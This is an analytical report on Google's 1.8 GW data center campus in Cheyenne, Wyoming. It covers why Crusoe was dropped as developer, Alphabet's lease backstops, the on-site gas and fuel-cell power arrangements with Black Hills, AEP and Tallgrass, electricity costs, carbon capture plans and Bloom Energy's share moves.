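The accounting makes a backstop attractive for Google because the recorded liability is much smaller than for a lease of its own. When a company's own long-term lease begins, it records the present value of the future rent as a liability, which would be more than $4 billion for the building in the worked example. Alphabet treats a backstop as a credit derivative, a contract whose value depends largely on how likely the other company is to default. At the end of June 2026, Alphabet's backstops had a maximum exposure of $43.8 billion and a recorded liability of only $815 million, just under 2% of the maximum.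 At that ratio, guaranteeing all 15 years of rent on the example building would add about $114 million.

This advantage would have appeared only once the campus opened, since a direct lease also stays off the balance sheet until it begins. Google still had reason to care about it, because Alphabet's long-term debt more than doubled in the first half of 2026, from $46.5 billion to $98.2 billion.

Backstops still carry risk, and Alphabet has to disclose them. Sean (2026) reports in *Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B* that they had reached $48.0 billion by the end of September, with another $27.7 billion promised. If a tenant defaults, Alphabet has to pay, but it can also take over the lease and use the data center itself or sublet it. Alphabet is short of computing capacity, so this would be a fairly tolerable outcome.

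The best-documented comparison is Google's deal with Fluidstack, an AI cloud company, and TeraWulf, a Bitcoin miner moving into AI data centers. In August 2025, Fluidstack signed three 10-year leases for more than 360 MW at TeraWulf's site in western New York. Cooley's *Fluidstack Announces Three Data Center Lease Agreements* (2025) values the leases at about $6.7 billion, of which Google guaranteed $3.2 billion. In return, Google received warrants (rights to buy shares) for about 14% of TeraWulf, according to Paul, Weiss' *TeraWulf to Expand AI Hosting Agreements with Fluidstack*.

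Google's guarantee covered less than half of the rent, but it came to almost $9 million per megawatt, which is close to what such a building costs. Google similarly guaranteed $1.4 billion at the Texas site that Cipher Mining leased to Fluidstack, or 76% to 93% of the expected construction cost. Google seems to have guaranteed enough to satisfy the lenders and left the landlords to bear the risk to their own profits.

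At the TeraWulf rate, Wyoming's 1.8 GW would have required a Google guarantee of about $16 billion, almost as much as all the backstops Alphabet had outstanding at the end of 2025. But only two months after Crusoe's pause, Google supported a similar project in Texas. *Eagle Point lends $1.3bn for an Anthropic data center* (Dina, 2026) describes a financing package of roughly $16 billion for a campus in Hubbard with its own gas-fired power plant. The developer is Nexus Data Centers, the main tenant is the AI company Anthropic, and Google guaranteed the safer part of the debt. Size and gas power alone are therefore unlikely to explain why Crusoe left Cheyenne without a lease.

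## Why did Crusoe fail to sign Google or Oracle?

Google wanted the Cheyenne site but did not want Crusoe to build on it, probably because of cost and schedule. No named person has confirmed that explanation, and Jean found in June that nobody would say publicly why Crusoe had left. The accounts of Google's worries, Oracle's doubts, the outage at Crusoe's Abilene campus and the trouble with its generators all come from anonymous sources. Companies and public records do confirm that Crusoe was finishing buildings at Abilene late, that OpenAI turned down an expansion there and Microsoft took it instead, and that Google kept Crusoe as the developer of a campus in Texas.

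### Google's worries about cost and timetable

Google was reportedly worried about the costs and timetable "under Crusoe's watch", but Torrence and colleagues give no figures or dates for the dispute. 杨 and Collins link those worries more firmly to Crusoe's removal, but both summarize Bloomberg without adding a source.

The reply that Crusoe's budget was within the customer's range is also anonymous, and it doesn't address the timetable. A budget within that range could still have been higher than a rival's. Both accounts could be true if Crusoe lowered its price after Google complained, but nobody has reported that it did.

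Other evidence suggests that Crusoe's buildings are expensive, but it is hard to apply to Wyoming. *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, an article from Cleanview, a firm that tracks data centers, puts the cost of a typical building without chips at $9 billion to $11 billion per gigawatt. Chase Lochmiller, Crusoe's chief executive, told Stanford students that Crusoe's buildings cost $19.2 billion per gigawatt, including the gas plants. Cleanview also quotes an OpenAI engineer, who told the news outlet The Information that Crusoe's "fail and iterate" strategy "has definitely not been cheap".

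Some of the gap may come from how people count gigawatts. Crusoe's $15 billion venture at Abilene works out to $12.5 billion per gigawatt of total power. Only about 824 MW of the 1.2 GW total reaches the computers, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. Dividing by 824 MW instead gives $18.2 billion per gigawatt, close to Lochmiller's figure. At Cheyenne, Tallgrass was paying for the power plant, so Crusoe's budget would not have included one.

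Google later kept Tallgrass's on-site power, although Carson Kearl, an analyst at the energy data company Enverus, told Jean that building your own power costs well over $100 per megawatt-hour. Google seems to have accepted an expensive power plan, so if it objected to cost, it was more likely objecting to the cost of the buildings or Crusoe's profit on them.

Crusoe's record gave a customer better grounds for worrying about the timetable. The first two buildings at Abilene took 12 months from the start of vertical construction, faster than any others Cleanview had measured. Crusoe then fell behind. Building permits show that it planned to finish the third and fourth buildings in March 2026, but they were still not online in June. Epoch AI has estimated when each building came into operation:

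| Buildings | In operation | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Late September 2025 | Crusoe's announcement, satellite images |
| 2 | Late December 2025 | State building filing, satellite images |
| 3 and 4 | Late May 2026 | Estimate: they looked complete in March, but Oracle still reported only 200 MW in April |
| 5 and 6 | By 10 September 2026 | Oracle's earnings call |
| 7 and 8 | About 1 November 2026 | Estimate from the pace of earlier buildings |

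The May estimate is probably a little early, since Cleanview's account of the June delay relies on Crusoe's own press release.

The target for the whole campus slipped as well. In early March, Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* gave mid-2026 as the completion date for the remaining six buildings, and Oracle insisted that claims of delay were inaccurate. By 27 March, Crusoe was promising to finish them by the end of the year. Going from clearing the land to a finished 1.2 GW campus in about two and a half years is still fast, but Amazon began a campus for Anthropic in Indiana at around the same time, and Cleanview's satellite analysis shows it passing 1 GW in March 2026, when Abilene had a fifth as much.

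In June, Black Hills gave an opening date of early 2028, slightly later than Crusoe's own target, so replacing Crusoe did not get Google an earlier opening. If the timetable was the problem, Google probably doubted that Crusoe would meet its dates.

### Oracle's doubts about Wyoming

When Crusoe sounded out Oracle about Wyoming, Oracle was skeptical of the power plan and reluctant to work with Crusoe beyond the first Stargate campus, people familiar with the situation told Torrence and colleagues. Oracle replied by email that "Crusoe remains a strong and reliable partner" and that it regularly assesses new sites with Crusoe and other companies.

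Oracle's on-the-record reply does not contradict the anonymous account, because a company can assess a site with a partner it respects and still turn the site down. Oracle also had reasons to be polite. In June it was still waiting for most of the buildings at Abilene, and its shareholders had sued over what it disclosed about its data center program, according to Tom's Hardware.

The reported doubts about power are plausible, though Oracle is unlikely to have objected to the technology alone. The Wyoming plan combined gas turbines with fuel cells, and Oracle has accepted on-site fuel cells at Project Jupiter, its 2.5 GW campus in New Mexico. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports that New Mexico's top land official rejected the pipeline meant to supply gas to the fuel cells, which could contribute to a delay of several years. The gas supply looked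 safer in Cheyenne because Tallgrass already had pipelines in the area.

Oracle's reported reluctance to work with Crusoe again is harder to explain. The dates don't fit well with the obvious cause, the faults at Abilene. Google was reportedly considering Wyoming by August 2025, so Crusoe had presumably approached Oracle before then, and the Abilene outage came the following winter. In a September press release, Crusoe (2025) quoted Mahesh Thiagarajan, an executive vice president at Oracle, praising its "unmatched execution in Abilene". Praise in a supplier's press release is weak evidence, but Oracle was also negotiating for much more space at Abilene at the time. Oracle's reluctance may have applied only to new locations, or it may have grown after Crusoe's first approach.

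Oracle might have turned down the Wyoming site no matter who was developing it. It reportedly had more than $100 billion of debt by March 2026 and was spending more cash than it brought in. In July, Axios reported that S&P had cut Oracle's credit rating to one step above junk. A multibillion-dollar lease on another campus would have strained its finances further.

### What went wrong at Abilene

Early in 2026, winter weather affected some of the liquid cooling equipment at Abilene and shut down data center buildings for days, people familiar with the incident told Bloomberg. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's massive Stargate data center canceled* describes "several buildings" going offline, but Epoch AI's timeline shows only two operating that winter, so the outage may have stopped most or all of the computing on the site. Epoch AI estimates that those two buildings and their chips cost $7.8 billion.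 Cleanview, citing The Information, says the site went offline "for days at a time" because of both power and cooling equipment, which suggests more than one incident.

Bloomberg's sources also said Crusoe had trouble running the gas generators, and that another company, VoltaGrid, came in to help power the buildings. Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene* lists the on-site plant as completed in January 2026, with a capacity of 360 MW from two makes of gas turbine. O'Brien (2026), in *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want*, reports that Oracle has described the plant as a backup, since the campus draws mainly on the Texas grid. Generator trouble alone would not normally take such a site offline.

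The companies' public replies explained little of this. In March, Oracle and Crusoe both said they were still working well together. Oracle also posted on X that reports about Abilene were "false and incorrect", that it and Crusoe were "operating in lockstep", and that two buildings were fully operational. All of that could be true of a site that had recovered from an outage weeks earlier. The best later evidence in Crusoe's favor is that the campus kept growing. In September, Oracle's Clay Magouyrk told investors that six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW of computing equipment, had been delivered to the customer.

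The cooling failure at Abilene mattered more than the generators to a customer considering Wyoming, because Cheyenne has colder winters and Crusoe would have supplied the buildings there but not the power plant. However, nobody has reported that Google raised the Abilene outage in its talks. Bloomberg's sources said only that "some technology companies" were becoming skeptical of Crusoe's ability to get huge data centers online and keep them running.

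Complaints about Crusoe's cloud service are even weaker evidence. *Crusoe*, a review of that service by Nanos, Nishball and Patel, describes its reliability at scale as "hit-or-miss" and reports that the company had to clean 20,000 fiber-optic cable ends at a site in Iceland. But the review covers Crusoe's business of renting out chips, whereas Google needed a company to construct buildings.

### The expansion that OpenAI declined and Microsoft took

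From mid-2025, Oracle, OpenAI and Crusoe discussed enlarging Abilene from 1.2 GW to about 2 GW, though Argus Media's *Stargate stall shows ERCOT's planning problem* (2026) puts the planned addition at 600 MW. They never completed a lease for the expansion. Bloomberg reported on 6 March 2026 that Oracle and OpenAI had dropped the plan after talks dragged on over financing and OpenAI's changing needs (Bloomberg Law, *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center*, 2026). Three days later, Anissa Gardizy of The Information reported that OpenAI had declined the space several weeks earlier.

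Unlike Google's decision in Wyoming, the decision not to expand Abilene has an on-the-record explanation. Sachin Katti, OpenAI's head of compute infrastructure, wrote that the company had considered expanding Abilene "but ultimately chose to put that additional capacity in other locations". In its angry posts, Oracle did not say whether the expansion was still planned, and a LinkedIn post that seemed to be an insider's confirmation turned out to be fake.

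The Information also reported that power for the expansion was about a year away. Tom's Hardware argues that, by then, OpenAI would have been paying for chips a generation behind Nvidia's latest, Vera Rubin. The delay was a drawback for a company in a hurry. The argument about chips is less convincing, because a customer can order newer ones for buildings that open later, and Microsoft soon took space at Abilene on a similar schedule.

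While Crusoe looked for another tenant, Nvidia paid it a $150 million deposit to secure the space and approached Meta about leasing it. Bloomberg reported that Nvidia wanted to keep its rival AMD's chips out of the site. No lease with Meta followed. On 27 March, three weeks after Bloomberg's first report, Crusoe (2026) announced a 900 MW campus for Microsoft next to the existing one. It will have two buildings, each with 336 MW of computing equipment, and its own 900 MW power plant. Crusoe expects to turn on power to the first building in mid-2027. Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* treats this as the site once intended for OpenAI and Oracle, and lists it as under construction as of July.

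In June, Bloomberg counted the dropped expansion as a setback for Crusoe, but the reported causes had more to do with Oracle and OpenAI than with the quality of Crusoe's work. Microsoft, which has long experience running data centers, took the site soon afterward. It chose the campus after the winter outage, and even though the site has a large on-site power plant and Crusoe had reportedly struggled to run a smaller one. The episode is better evidence that Crusoe can find customers for its capacity than that customers avoid the company. Still, the two customers who knew the campus best did not take more of it, which is less flattering to Crusoe.

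In July, soon after the Wyoming pause, Crusoe (2026) and the energy company Lancium announced a 1 GW campus in Childress, Texas, for an unnamed "leading hyperscale technology company". Lancium owns the land and will manage the energy infrastructure. This deal means a general loss of trust in Crusoe among large customers can't explain what happened in Wyoming.

### Did local opposition stop the work?

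The commentary *Wyoming And Spokane Data Center Pauses Show NIMBY Fury Has Shifted* presents Crusoe's pause as part of a pattern of "not in my back yard" (NIMBY) resistance, even though it repeats Crusoe's statement that the customer had asked for the pause. It compares the pause with a decision by Avista, a utility in Washington State, to stop processing a request for a 500 MW data center in Spokane County. Avista had received more than 5,000 community complaints, and the city council was considering a moratorium.

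Nothing connects local backlash to Crusoe's removal, though Axios reports that such backlash is a serious obstacle for data centers elsewhere. The Cheyenne project went ahead without Crusoe, and the neighbors had the same reasons to worry whoever put it up. Tallgrass officials told Jean that Crusoe's exit would change only the sign on the buildings. The county had also approved the project five months before the pause.

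### Did Google simply want to own the site?

Google ended up owning the Cheyenne site, so perhaps Crusoe lost because it was offering a lease and Google never wanted one. Walter describes Google as building the project itself. If this explanation is right, Crusoe's costs and delays hardly mattered.

But Crusoe had already agreed to sell Google its Goodnight campus near Amarillo, Texas, according to New Project Media's *Crusoe adds natural gas, storage to Texas Panhandle energy mix*, and it stayed on as the developer. Google could have bought the Cheyenne land on the same terms.

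The neocloud lease discussed for Wyoming and Alphabet's leases elsewhere suggest that Google was open to using data centers it didn't own. Google is also working with outside developers at Cheyenne, including Related Digital, which owns a site near Detroit where Oracle is developing capacity for OpenAI. A preference for ownership may explain why the final deal was a purchase, but it can't explain why Crusoe had no part in the construction.

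### Why did Google keep Crusoe in Texas?

Google kept working with Crusoe in Texas, which would be odd if it thought the company was too slow or too expensive for Wyoming. *Crusoe Goodnight Campus* reports that Google confirmed the Texas partnership to Cleanview, and Crusoe still described itself as the campus's developer in November 2026. By then Google had direct experience of Crusoe's work and did not have to rely on reports from Abilene.

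This counts strongly against the idea that Google considered Crusoe incompetent, but less strongly against a dispute over price or dates in Wyoming. Google had made its deal in Texas by August 2025, before the outage and the worst of the delays at Abilene, and changing developers during construction is expensive. At Cheyenne, Google could leave at little cost because the data center buildings had not gone up and it had no signed agreement with Crusoe.

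A new contract signed after June would be stronger evidence of Google's confidence. The Energy Mag's *Crusoe Plans $1B Texas AI Data Center Expansion, Pursues Nuclear Power* (2026) reports that state filings from July describe an expansion of the Texas campus but don't identify a tenant.

The Texas project is also smaller. Its first phase may have four buildings drawing up to 530 MW in total, or about 130 MW each, compared with about 360 MW for each building planned at Cheyenne. Google could reasonably have trusted Crusoe with the smaller job while doubting its price or schedule for the larger one. Those doubts would have been stronger because Crusoe was running late at Abilene, and both Tallgrass and Black Hills were willing to proceed without it.

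## How will the campus get its power, and why did that work continue?

Most of the campus's electricity will come from natural gas, in two power plants next to the data center. Tallgrass owns the plant with gas turbines, and American Electric Power (AEP), an Ohio-based utility, owns most of the plant with fuel cells. Black Hills will buy both plants' output, add power from its own grid and sell all of it to Google. Crusoe was not a party to any of the main power contracts, so its departure did not end them.

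### Where the electricity will come from

Fuel cells make electricity from gas through a chemical reaction, without burning it. AEP plans to install 702 MW of Bloom Energy fuel cells for about $4 billion. AEP owns 92% of the project and funds advised by Basalt Infrastructure Partners own the rest, according to *AEP to Invest $4B in 702 MW Bloom Energy Fuel Cell Plant* (Williams, 2026). The state's air permit allows up to 900 MW of fuel cells on the site.

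Tallgrass's Cheyenne Power Hub will have two turbines from Mitsubishi Power, which expects them to supply about 1,150 MW. They are combined-cycle units, which use the turbines' hot exhaust to make steam and generate more electricity from it. The pair would produce 1,330 MW under standard test conditions, but Measured AI reports that they will produce 12.7% less in Cheyenne, mainly because the air is thin at about 6,200 feet above sea level.

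Tallgrass also plans dozens of smaller turbines, some on trailers. They can supply the first buildings while the large turbines are under construction, and provide backup power afterward. The state's air permit, issued on 2 July 2026, allows 16 permanent small turbines and 24 temporary ones. Less than three weeks later, Tallgrass applied to use 54 small turbines with less total output instead, so this part of the plant was still unsettled.

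The gas will come from Tallgrass's Rockies Express Pipeline through a new 7.2-mile branch that can carry 419,000 dekatherms a day. An efficient gas plant uses roughly 7 dekatherms per megawatt-hour, so the branch could fuel about 2.5 GW of continuous generation.

Black Hills will supply up to 590 MW from its grid. It will also spend $1.8 billion on new gas-fired plants to support the data center (Pattanaik, 2026, *Black Hills to invest $1.8bn in gas power for Google data centre*). Those plants are probably meant mainly to back the 590 MW, since Black Hills has little capacity to spare.

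| Source | Owner | Capacity | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel cells | AEP (92%), Basalt funds (8%) | 702 MW | About $4bn |
| Gas turbines | Tallgrass | About 1,150 MW from the two large units, plus smaller ones | Over $7bn |
| Grid service | Black Hills | Up to 590 MW | $1.8bn in new gas plants |

A private network, or microgrid, will join these sources. Tallgrass owns the substation at its center. About twenty lines, each 1.5 miles long, will run from that substation to Google's buildings, and two half-mile lines will connect it to Black Hills' new Robinson Substation and the wider grid. Google is paying for Robinson, which costs about $20.5 million. Black Hills will manage the microgrid.

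Crusoe's Matt Field called this "bring your own power", and the air permit application described the plant as "behind-the-meter", which normally means a customer takes electricity directly from generators on its own side of the utility's meter. But in July, Tallgrass told the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission that every generator would sell its entire output to Black Hills, which would resell it to the data center. Google told Wyoming's regulator in August that it would buy electricity from the utility. The power plants are on-site, but Google will be a retail customer of Black Hills, so the large-load tariff applies to it.

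### Why build power plants instead of waiting for the grid?

Connecting a very large customer to the grid can take years because the utility has to study the effects, build lines and find enough generation. Mondaq's *From Rejection to National Rulemaking* describes on-site power as a practical response to these delays, which can cost a project millions of dollars a month. Heatmap reports that KR Sridhar, chief executive of Bloom, has called on-site gas power "a necessity" for AI construction, though his company sells fuel cells and has a commercial interest in that view.

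Waiting would not have helped much in Cheyenne, where Black Hills' system has never supplied more than 439 MW at once. In its quarterly report to investors, *Form 10-Q* (2026), Black Hills Corp. said it expected to be 95 MW short of capacity from 2027, even without counting its large-load customers' needs. A 1.8 GW campus therefore needed new power plants. Building them beside the data center avoided the need for long new transmission lines, and a major gas pipeline already ran nearby.

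The grid connection is still useful because it can bring in power when on-site generators fail and carry out up to 600 MW of surplus power. This export limit is separate from the 590 MW of grid service, which brings power to the campus.

### Is it 1.8 GW, 2.7 GW or 702 MW?

The campus will need about 1.8 GW when it is complete. The 2.7 GW figure is the supply, which Enerdata's *Black Hills signs deal with Google to supply 2.7 GW of power* (2026) calls the "total resource portfolio". It matches the sum of 590 MW from the grid and about 2.1 GW on the microgrid. The fuel cells and the two large turbines account for 1.85 GW of the microgrid total, and the smaller turbines presumably provide the rest.

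The extra 0.9 GW is a reserve for breakdowns and maintenance. If one of the two large 580 MW turbines failed, the campus would still have about 2.1 GW. If both failed at once, it would have about 1.5 GW and would need to reduce its computing. The tariff requires capacity of at least 115% of a customer's peak demand, or 2.07 GW here, so Google is arranging considerably more than the minimum.

An earlier 2.7 GW figure measured something else. In January, Power Magazine reported that the county had approved 2.7 GW of gas-fired generation, all of it in Tallgrass's project. The turbines in the July air permit add up to 2.76 GW under standard test conditions but only 2.20 GW at Cheyenne's altitude, so the January figure was probably the turbines' standard rating, without any grid power. Jean and others then used 2.7 GW as the size of the data center, which made the campus appear to have grown by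 half, but Black Hills was still describing a 1.8 GW data center in August.

MATR's *Google Commits $17 Billion to Wyoming Data Center Expansion* (2026) made the opposite mistake, stating that Google would build a 702 MW data center. That figure is the capacity of AEP's fuel cell plant, as Telecompaper reported. Running constantly at full output, the fuel cells could supply 39% of the completed campus's demand.

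### Would the campus use three times as much electricity as Wyoming?

At full demand, the campus would use about as much electricity as the rest of Wyoming does now. Several reports wrongly claimed it would use nearly three times as much, including *How Black Hills Energy Is Preparing For Surge Of Power-Hungry Wyoming Data Centers* (Jean, 2026), which attributes the claim to industry analysts.

For the claim to be right, Wyoming would have to use only about 0.9 GW on average, a third of 2.7 GW. Annual figures from the federal Energy Information Administration put the state's retail electricity sales at roughly 17 million megawatt-hours, about twice that level:

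- Wyoming's average demand: 17 million MWh ÷ 8,760 hours = 1.94 GW
- The campus at full demand all year: 1.8 GW × 8,760 hours = 15.8 million MWh
- The campus as a share of the state: 15.8 ÷ 17 = 93%

Even a data center that drew 2.7 GW all year would use only 1.4 times as much electricity as the state, and this one will draw less because the 2.7 GW includes its reserves. Black Hills' peak in Cheyenne is another reason to doubt the claim. If the whole state averaged 0.9 GW, the peak of this one local utility would be almost half the state average.

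Roughly doubling a state's electricity use is still extraordinary. Wyoming's power plants could produce 10.8 GW in 2024, according to federal data that Jean cites, but the state exports much of its electricity.

### The contracts behind the equipment

AEP made the largest early commitment. In January 2026 it bought fuel cells from Bloom for about $2.65 billion and leased 86.8 acres from Tallgrass for them. It also has a 20-year agreement to sell all of the plant's output to Google, although the electricity will pass through Black Hills.

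That agreement was conditional. According to Measured AI, the two sides extended the deadline for meeting its conditions in June 2026 and kept a decision point in December. AEP could order equipment before the Cheyenne project was certain because it had protected itself in case the deal failed. Its chief financial officer said AEP could make the customer take the fuel cells for their cost plus about 10%, which would be $2.9 billion on the purchase price alone. Google could also use them at another site, which he said "could be anywhere in the U.S."

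The Form 10-Q describes the equipment agreement that Black Hills and the customer signed on 22 April as a "bridge agreement" to last while they negotiated final terms. The customer's refundable advances totaled about $201 million in early May and $285 million by the end of June. In July, the parties raised the limit to $377 million and extended the agreement to 31 August. Evans told analysts in August that the reserved equipment would not cover the whole 1.8 GW.

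Black Hills announced the final agreements on 6 October. They name Google as the customer and, unlike the April agreement, cover the long-term supply of electricity, through 2048.

The published delivery dates differ because they refer to different stages. In June, Tallgrass expected to start its first generators in 2027 and to begin serving the data center in early 2028. Enerdata reports that demand will ramp up between 2027 and 2030, so the site may take some power in 2027 for construction and testing. AEP aims to have its fuel cells running by late 2028. If Google's first building opens early that year, it will probably depend mostly on turbines and the grid.

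### Why Crusoe's exit did not stop this work

Google, or a customer that was almost certainly Google, dealt directly with AEP and Black Hills. AEP bought its equipment from Bloom and leased its land from Tallgrass, which had owned the power plant site since December 2025. Crusoe had only the buildings, so when it left, the companies did not have to transfer the power contracts to a new developer or renegotiate them.

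The power companies also had good reasons not to wait for a replacement developer. AEP's fuel cells must be ready by the end of 2028 to qualify for a federal tax credit. Major parts for Tallgrass's large turbines were due to start arriving in July 2026, a month after Crusoe announced its pause. A power plant takes longer to build than a data center, so stopping work on it could have delayed the whole campus even if Google found another developer quickly.

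These contracts allowed the project to survive but did not guarantee its survival. As of June, Google could still have asked Black Hills to return its advances and moved the fuel cells to another state. The project continued mainly because Google still wanted the site. The June extension of AEP's agreement could be a sign that Crusoe's exit caused some difficulty, but no one has publicly connected the two.

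### Who pays, and what could go wrong?

Most utility customers share the cost of power plants and lines through common rates. If a utility builds a plant for one enormous customer and that customer leaves, everyone else may have to pay for it. Wyoming's large-load tariff is meant to prevent this.

Black Hills developed the tariff with Microsoft, and Wyoming's Public Service Commission approved it in 2016, calling it "the beginning of a controlled experiment". The tariff is open to customers that need at least 13 MW, according to *Data Center Briefing* (Bush, 2024), a Black Hills presentation to state legislators. Each customer negotiates its own contract and pays Black Hills' costs of serving it. The customer gets no share of the utility's existing power plants, so it must arrange enough capacity of its own. Black Hills also requires it to own backup generation on its site.

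Wes Ashton, a Black Hills vice president, sums up the policy as "the cost-causer is the cost-payer". Google has separately promised to pay for all the power it uses, as Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Google pledges millions in local taxes and STEM grants for Wyoming project*. The promise adds little to what the tariff already requires, but breaking it would embarrass Google.

In June 2026, Black Hills asked the commission to approve a related charge for transmission lines. Large customers would pay the full cost of new transmission built for them and a share of the cost of the existing system. They would have to give binding ten-year forecasts of their demand, which they could raise but not lower. They would also have to provide collateral and pay a fee if they left.

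Black Hills points to its record as evidence that the tariff works. It told a Cheyenne forum that it had requested only one rate increase in ten years, while serving about a dozen data center sites. Jean notes that this counts only base rates, and that Black Hills adjusts bills separately for the cost of fuel and purchased power. The record also comes from a time when the entire system, data centers included, used less than a quarter of the power Google's campus will need.

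No large customer has yet left or sharply cut its demand, which would be the tariff's hardest test. Black Hills serves Microsoft and Meta mainly by buying electricity on the market for them, so it has relatively little to lose if they leave. It has more at stake with Google, because it will spend $1.8 billion on its own power plants to serve that company. That spending equals 38% of its existing five-year plan of $4.7 billion, which did not include this project. The exit fee that Black Hills proposed in June is for transmission, so protection for the power plants depends on the terms it negotiated with Google.

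The April agreement shows that this kind of risk can arise before a plant exists. At the end of June, Black Hills owed the customer $285 million in refundable advances and had $71.5 million in cash. The utility planned to borrow and sell shares if the customer demanded its money back. It might have recovered some of the cost by selling its places in the queue for equipment, but its shareholders would have carried the risk in the meantime. Measured AI found nothing in the public tariff rules about how Black Hills should handle such advances.

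Opponents have not yet made a full case against Black Hills' approach. Two industrial customers, Dyno Nobel and Cheyenne Renewable Diesel, hired consultants to examine the transmission proposal, and the state's consumer advocate was reviewing it, but none had taken a position as of August. Williams expects regulators to look closely at how Black Hills divides costs between Google and its other customers, especially if the new plants have no buyer for their power.

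The commission may soon have much more to supervise. In November 2026, the utility was working on 3 GW of near-term data center projects, nearly seven times its record peak (Howland, 2026, *Bright Horizon utility lands Microsoft data center deals amid Wyoming buildout*). If several customers reduced their plans at the same time, the utility would need many of these protections at once.

### What will the electricity cost?

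The Enverus analyst Carson Kearl, who put the cost of building your own power at well over $100 per megawatt-hour, expected around $150 with carbon capture. He was speaking generally, and the prices in Google's contracts are not public. At full demand the campus would use 15.8 million megawatt-hours a year, which gives these approximate bills:

| Average demand | At $100 per MWh | At $150 per MWh |
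|---|---|---|
| 1.8 GW, full demand all year | $1.58bn | $2.37bn |
| 1.44 GW, 80% of full demand | $1.26bn | $1.89bn |

Kearl's lower figure looks reasonable for the fuel cells. If AEP recovers its $4 billion over 20 years at 8% interest and the plant runs at 90% of capacity, construction alone would cost about $74 per megawatt-hour. Gas at $3 per dekatherm would add roughly $21, for a total of $95 before maintenance. The tax credit would reduce that total, and replacing worn-out cells would raise it.

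By comparison, industrial customers of Black Hills' electric utilities paid an average of $77 per megawatt-hour in the first half of 2026, based on revenue and sales in its Form 10-Q. Paying $100 instead would cost a full 1.8 GW campus about $30 million more a month. But the campus would bring in about $270 million a month at the rent in Cipher Mining's Texas lease. On these rough numbers, the rent from opening one month sooner would cover the extra power cost for about nine months.

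Electricity is also a fairly small part of the cost of AI computing. At the rate per gigawatt that Oracle planned to spend on chips for Abilene, the chips for Cheyenne would cost $60 billion, or $12 billion a year if they last five years. Google designs many of its own chips and may pay less, but expensive power is still unlikely to determine whether a campus like this makes money.

### How firm is the carbon capture plan?

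Google has publicly promised to capture carbon dioxide from the project, as Bleizeffer (2026) reports in *Google commits to spending $17B on AI data centers in Wyoming*. AEP plans to capture carbon at the fuel cell plant and aims for near-zero emissions. As of mid-October, however, it had not published the method, the share of emissions it would capture, or how it would transport and store the gas, according to Williams.

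The plan is technically plausible because Tallgrass's storage hub is nearby and fuel cells produce a more concentrated stream of carbon dioxide than turbines do, which makes the gas easier to separate. Google's promise is stronger than the original plan, since the July 2025 announcement said only that the hub could take the campus's emissions.

Capturing carbon at the fuel cells would not reduce the turbines' emissions. The fuel cells could supply at most 39% of the completed campus's electricity, and the turbines would probably supply most of the rest. Udinmwen's article describes Google as pushing carbon capture "to 1GW". That is more than the fuel cells' capacity, so it may mean Google hopes to extend capture to other generators. The air permit puts the site's potential greenhouse gas emissions at 10.4 million tons a year. Actual emissions should be lower, because that figure assumes much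 heavier use of the generators than the campus will need.

So far, the commitments to produce electricity are much firmer than the commitments to capture its emissions. AEP has bought fuel cells and has a 20-year buyer for their output, and Black Hills has agreed to supply Google through 2048. The fuel cells can run without capture equipment, which on Kearl's estimates would add about $800 million a year to costs if it covered the whole campus. Google aims to use carbon-free energy every hour by 2030, but it can't do that at Cheyenne with gas plants unless it captures nearly all of their emissions, including those from the turbines.

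## What did the pause say about demand for AI computing?

Crusoe's pause was weak evidence about demand for AI computing, because the customer still wanted the campus. But Crusoe announced it during a week when investors were nervous about AI shares, and the news added to worries that technology companies were about to slow their spending on data centers. Two less alarming explanations were that the problem was specific to Crusoe, or that too many developers were competing for too few customers.

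### Why Bloom Energy's shares fell

Shares in Bloom Energy, which makes the campus's fuel cells, fell $23.69 on 10 June to close at $235.92, according to 龙, a drop of 9.1%. They closed at $248.88 the next day, recovering a little over half of the loss. 杨 puts the rise at more than 6%, but the two closing prices give 5.5%.

Investors who wanted to act on the news had few shares to sell. Crusoe and Tallgrass were private companies, and nobody had yet named Google. Bloom was listed, and AEP's order of about $2.65 billion in fuel cells for Cheyenne equaled almost three-quarters of the revenue Bloom then expected for all of 2026. Bloom's share price had also more than doubled since January, so investors were already counting on orders like this one to turn into sales.

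Morgan Stanley thought the danger to Bloom was limited. Asianet Newsable reports that the bank's analyst counted the order as part of a larger agreement that lets AEP buy 1 GW of fuel cells, and expected the contract terms to protect Bloom's earnings. That was reasonable, since the fuel cells could go to another state.

Much of the market also fell on 10 June. Newsday (2026) reported that the Nasdaq index lost 2%, Nvidia 3.7% and the chip company Broadcom 5.1%. Super Micro Computer, which sells AI servers, dropped 28% after saying it would raise $7 billion from investors. The war with Iran was pushing up oil prices, US consumer prices had risen at their fastest rate in three years, and some investors may have been selling AI shares to raise cash for SpaceX's stock market debut.

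AI shares had been sliding before Crusoe made its statement. *Wall Street holds steadier as AI stocks recover* (Choe, 2026) reports that the S&P 500 fell 2.6% on 5 June, its worst day since October. Another sell-off was under way on the day of the statement, and *Mystery NASDAQ selloff adds tension into a make-or-break week* (Choe, 2026) reports that the index was down 1.7% by early afternoon. It had recovered most of that by the close.

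Some traders had also bought Bloom shares in the hope that the company would join the S&P 500, and 龙 reports that they sold quickly on 10 June. If Bloom would have fallen as far as Nvidia or Broadcom anyway, about 4 to 5 percentage points of its loss are left to explain, and these traders' sales account for part of that. The estimate is rough because Bloom's shares may normally swing more than those of much larger companies. Black Hills had also told investors before trading began that the project was going ahead, which weakens the case for blaming Crusoe.

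The rebound is just as hard to interpret. On 11 June, Bloomberg reported that Google was finalizing a deal for the site, which was good news for Bloom. But the same day, US shares had their best day in two months after President Trump called off a threat to bomb Iran, according to WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 6/11/2026* (2026).

Bloom's worst day of the three came in November, when Google confirmed its plans. Ehsan (2026), in *Google Is Spending $17 Billion on a Wyoming Data Center*, reports that the shares fell 16.4%, even though Bloom announced a separate 900 MW agreement the same day. AI shares in general were falling after the midterm elections, in which Texans elected a governor who had campaigned for a moratorium on new data centers.

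| Date | News about the campus | Bloom's shares | Wider market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 June | Black Hills says the project continues, a day after Crusoe's statement | Down 9.1%, to $235.92 | Nasdaq down 2.0% |
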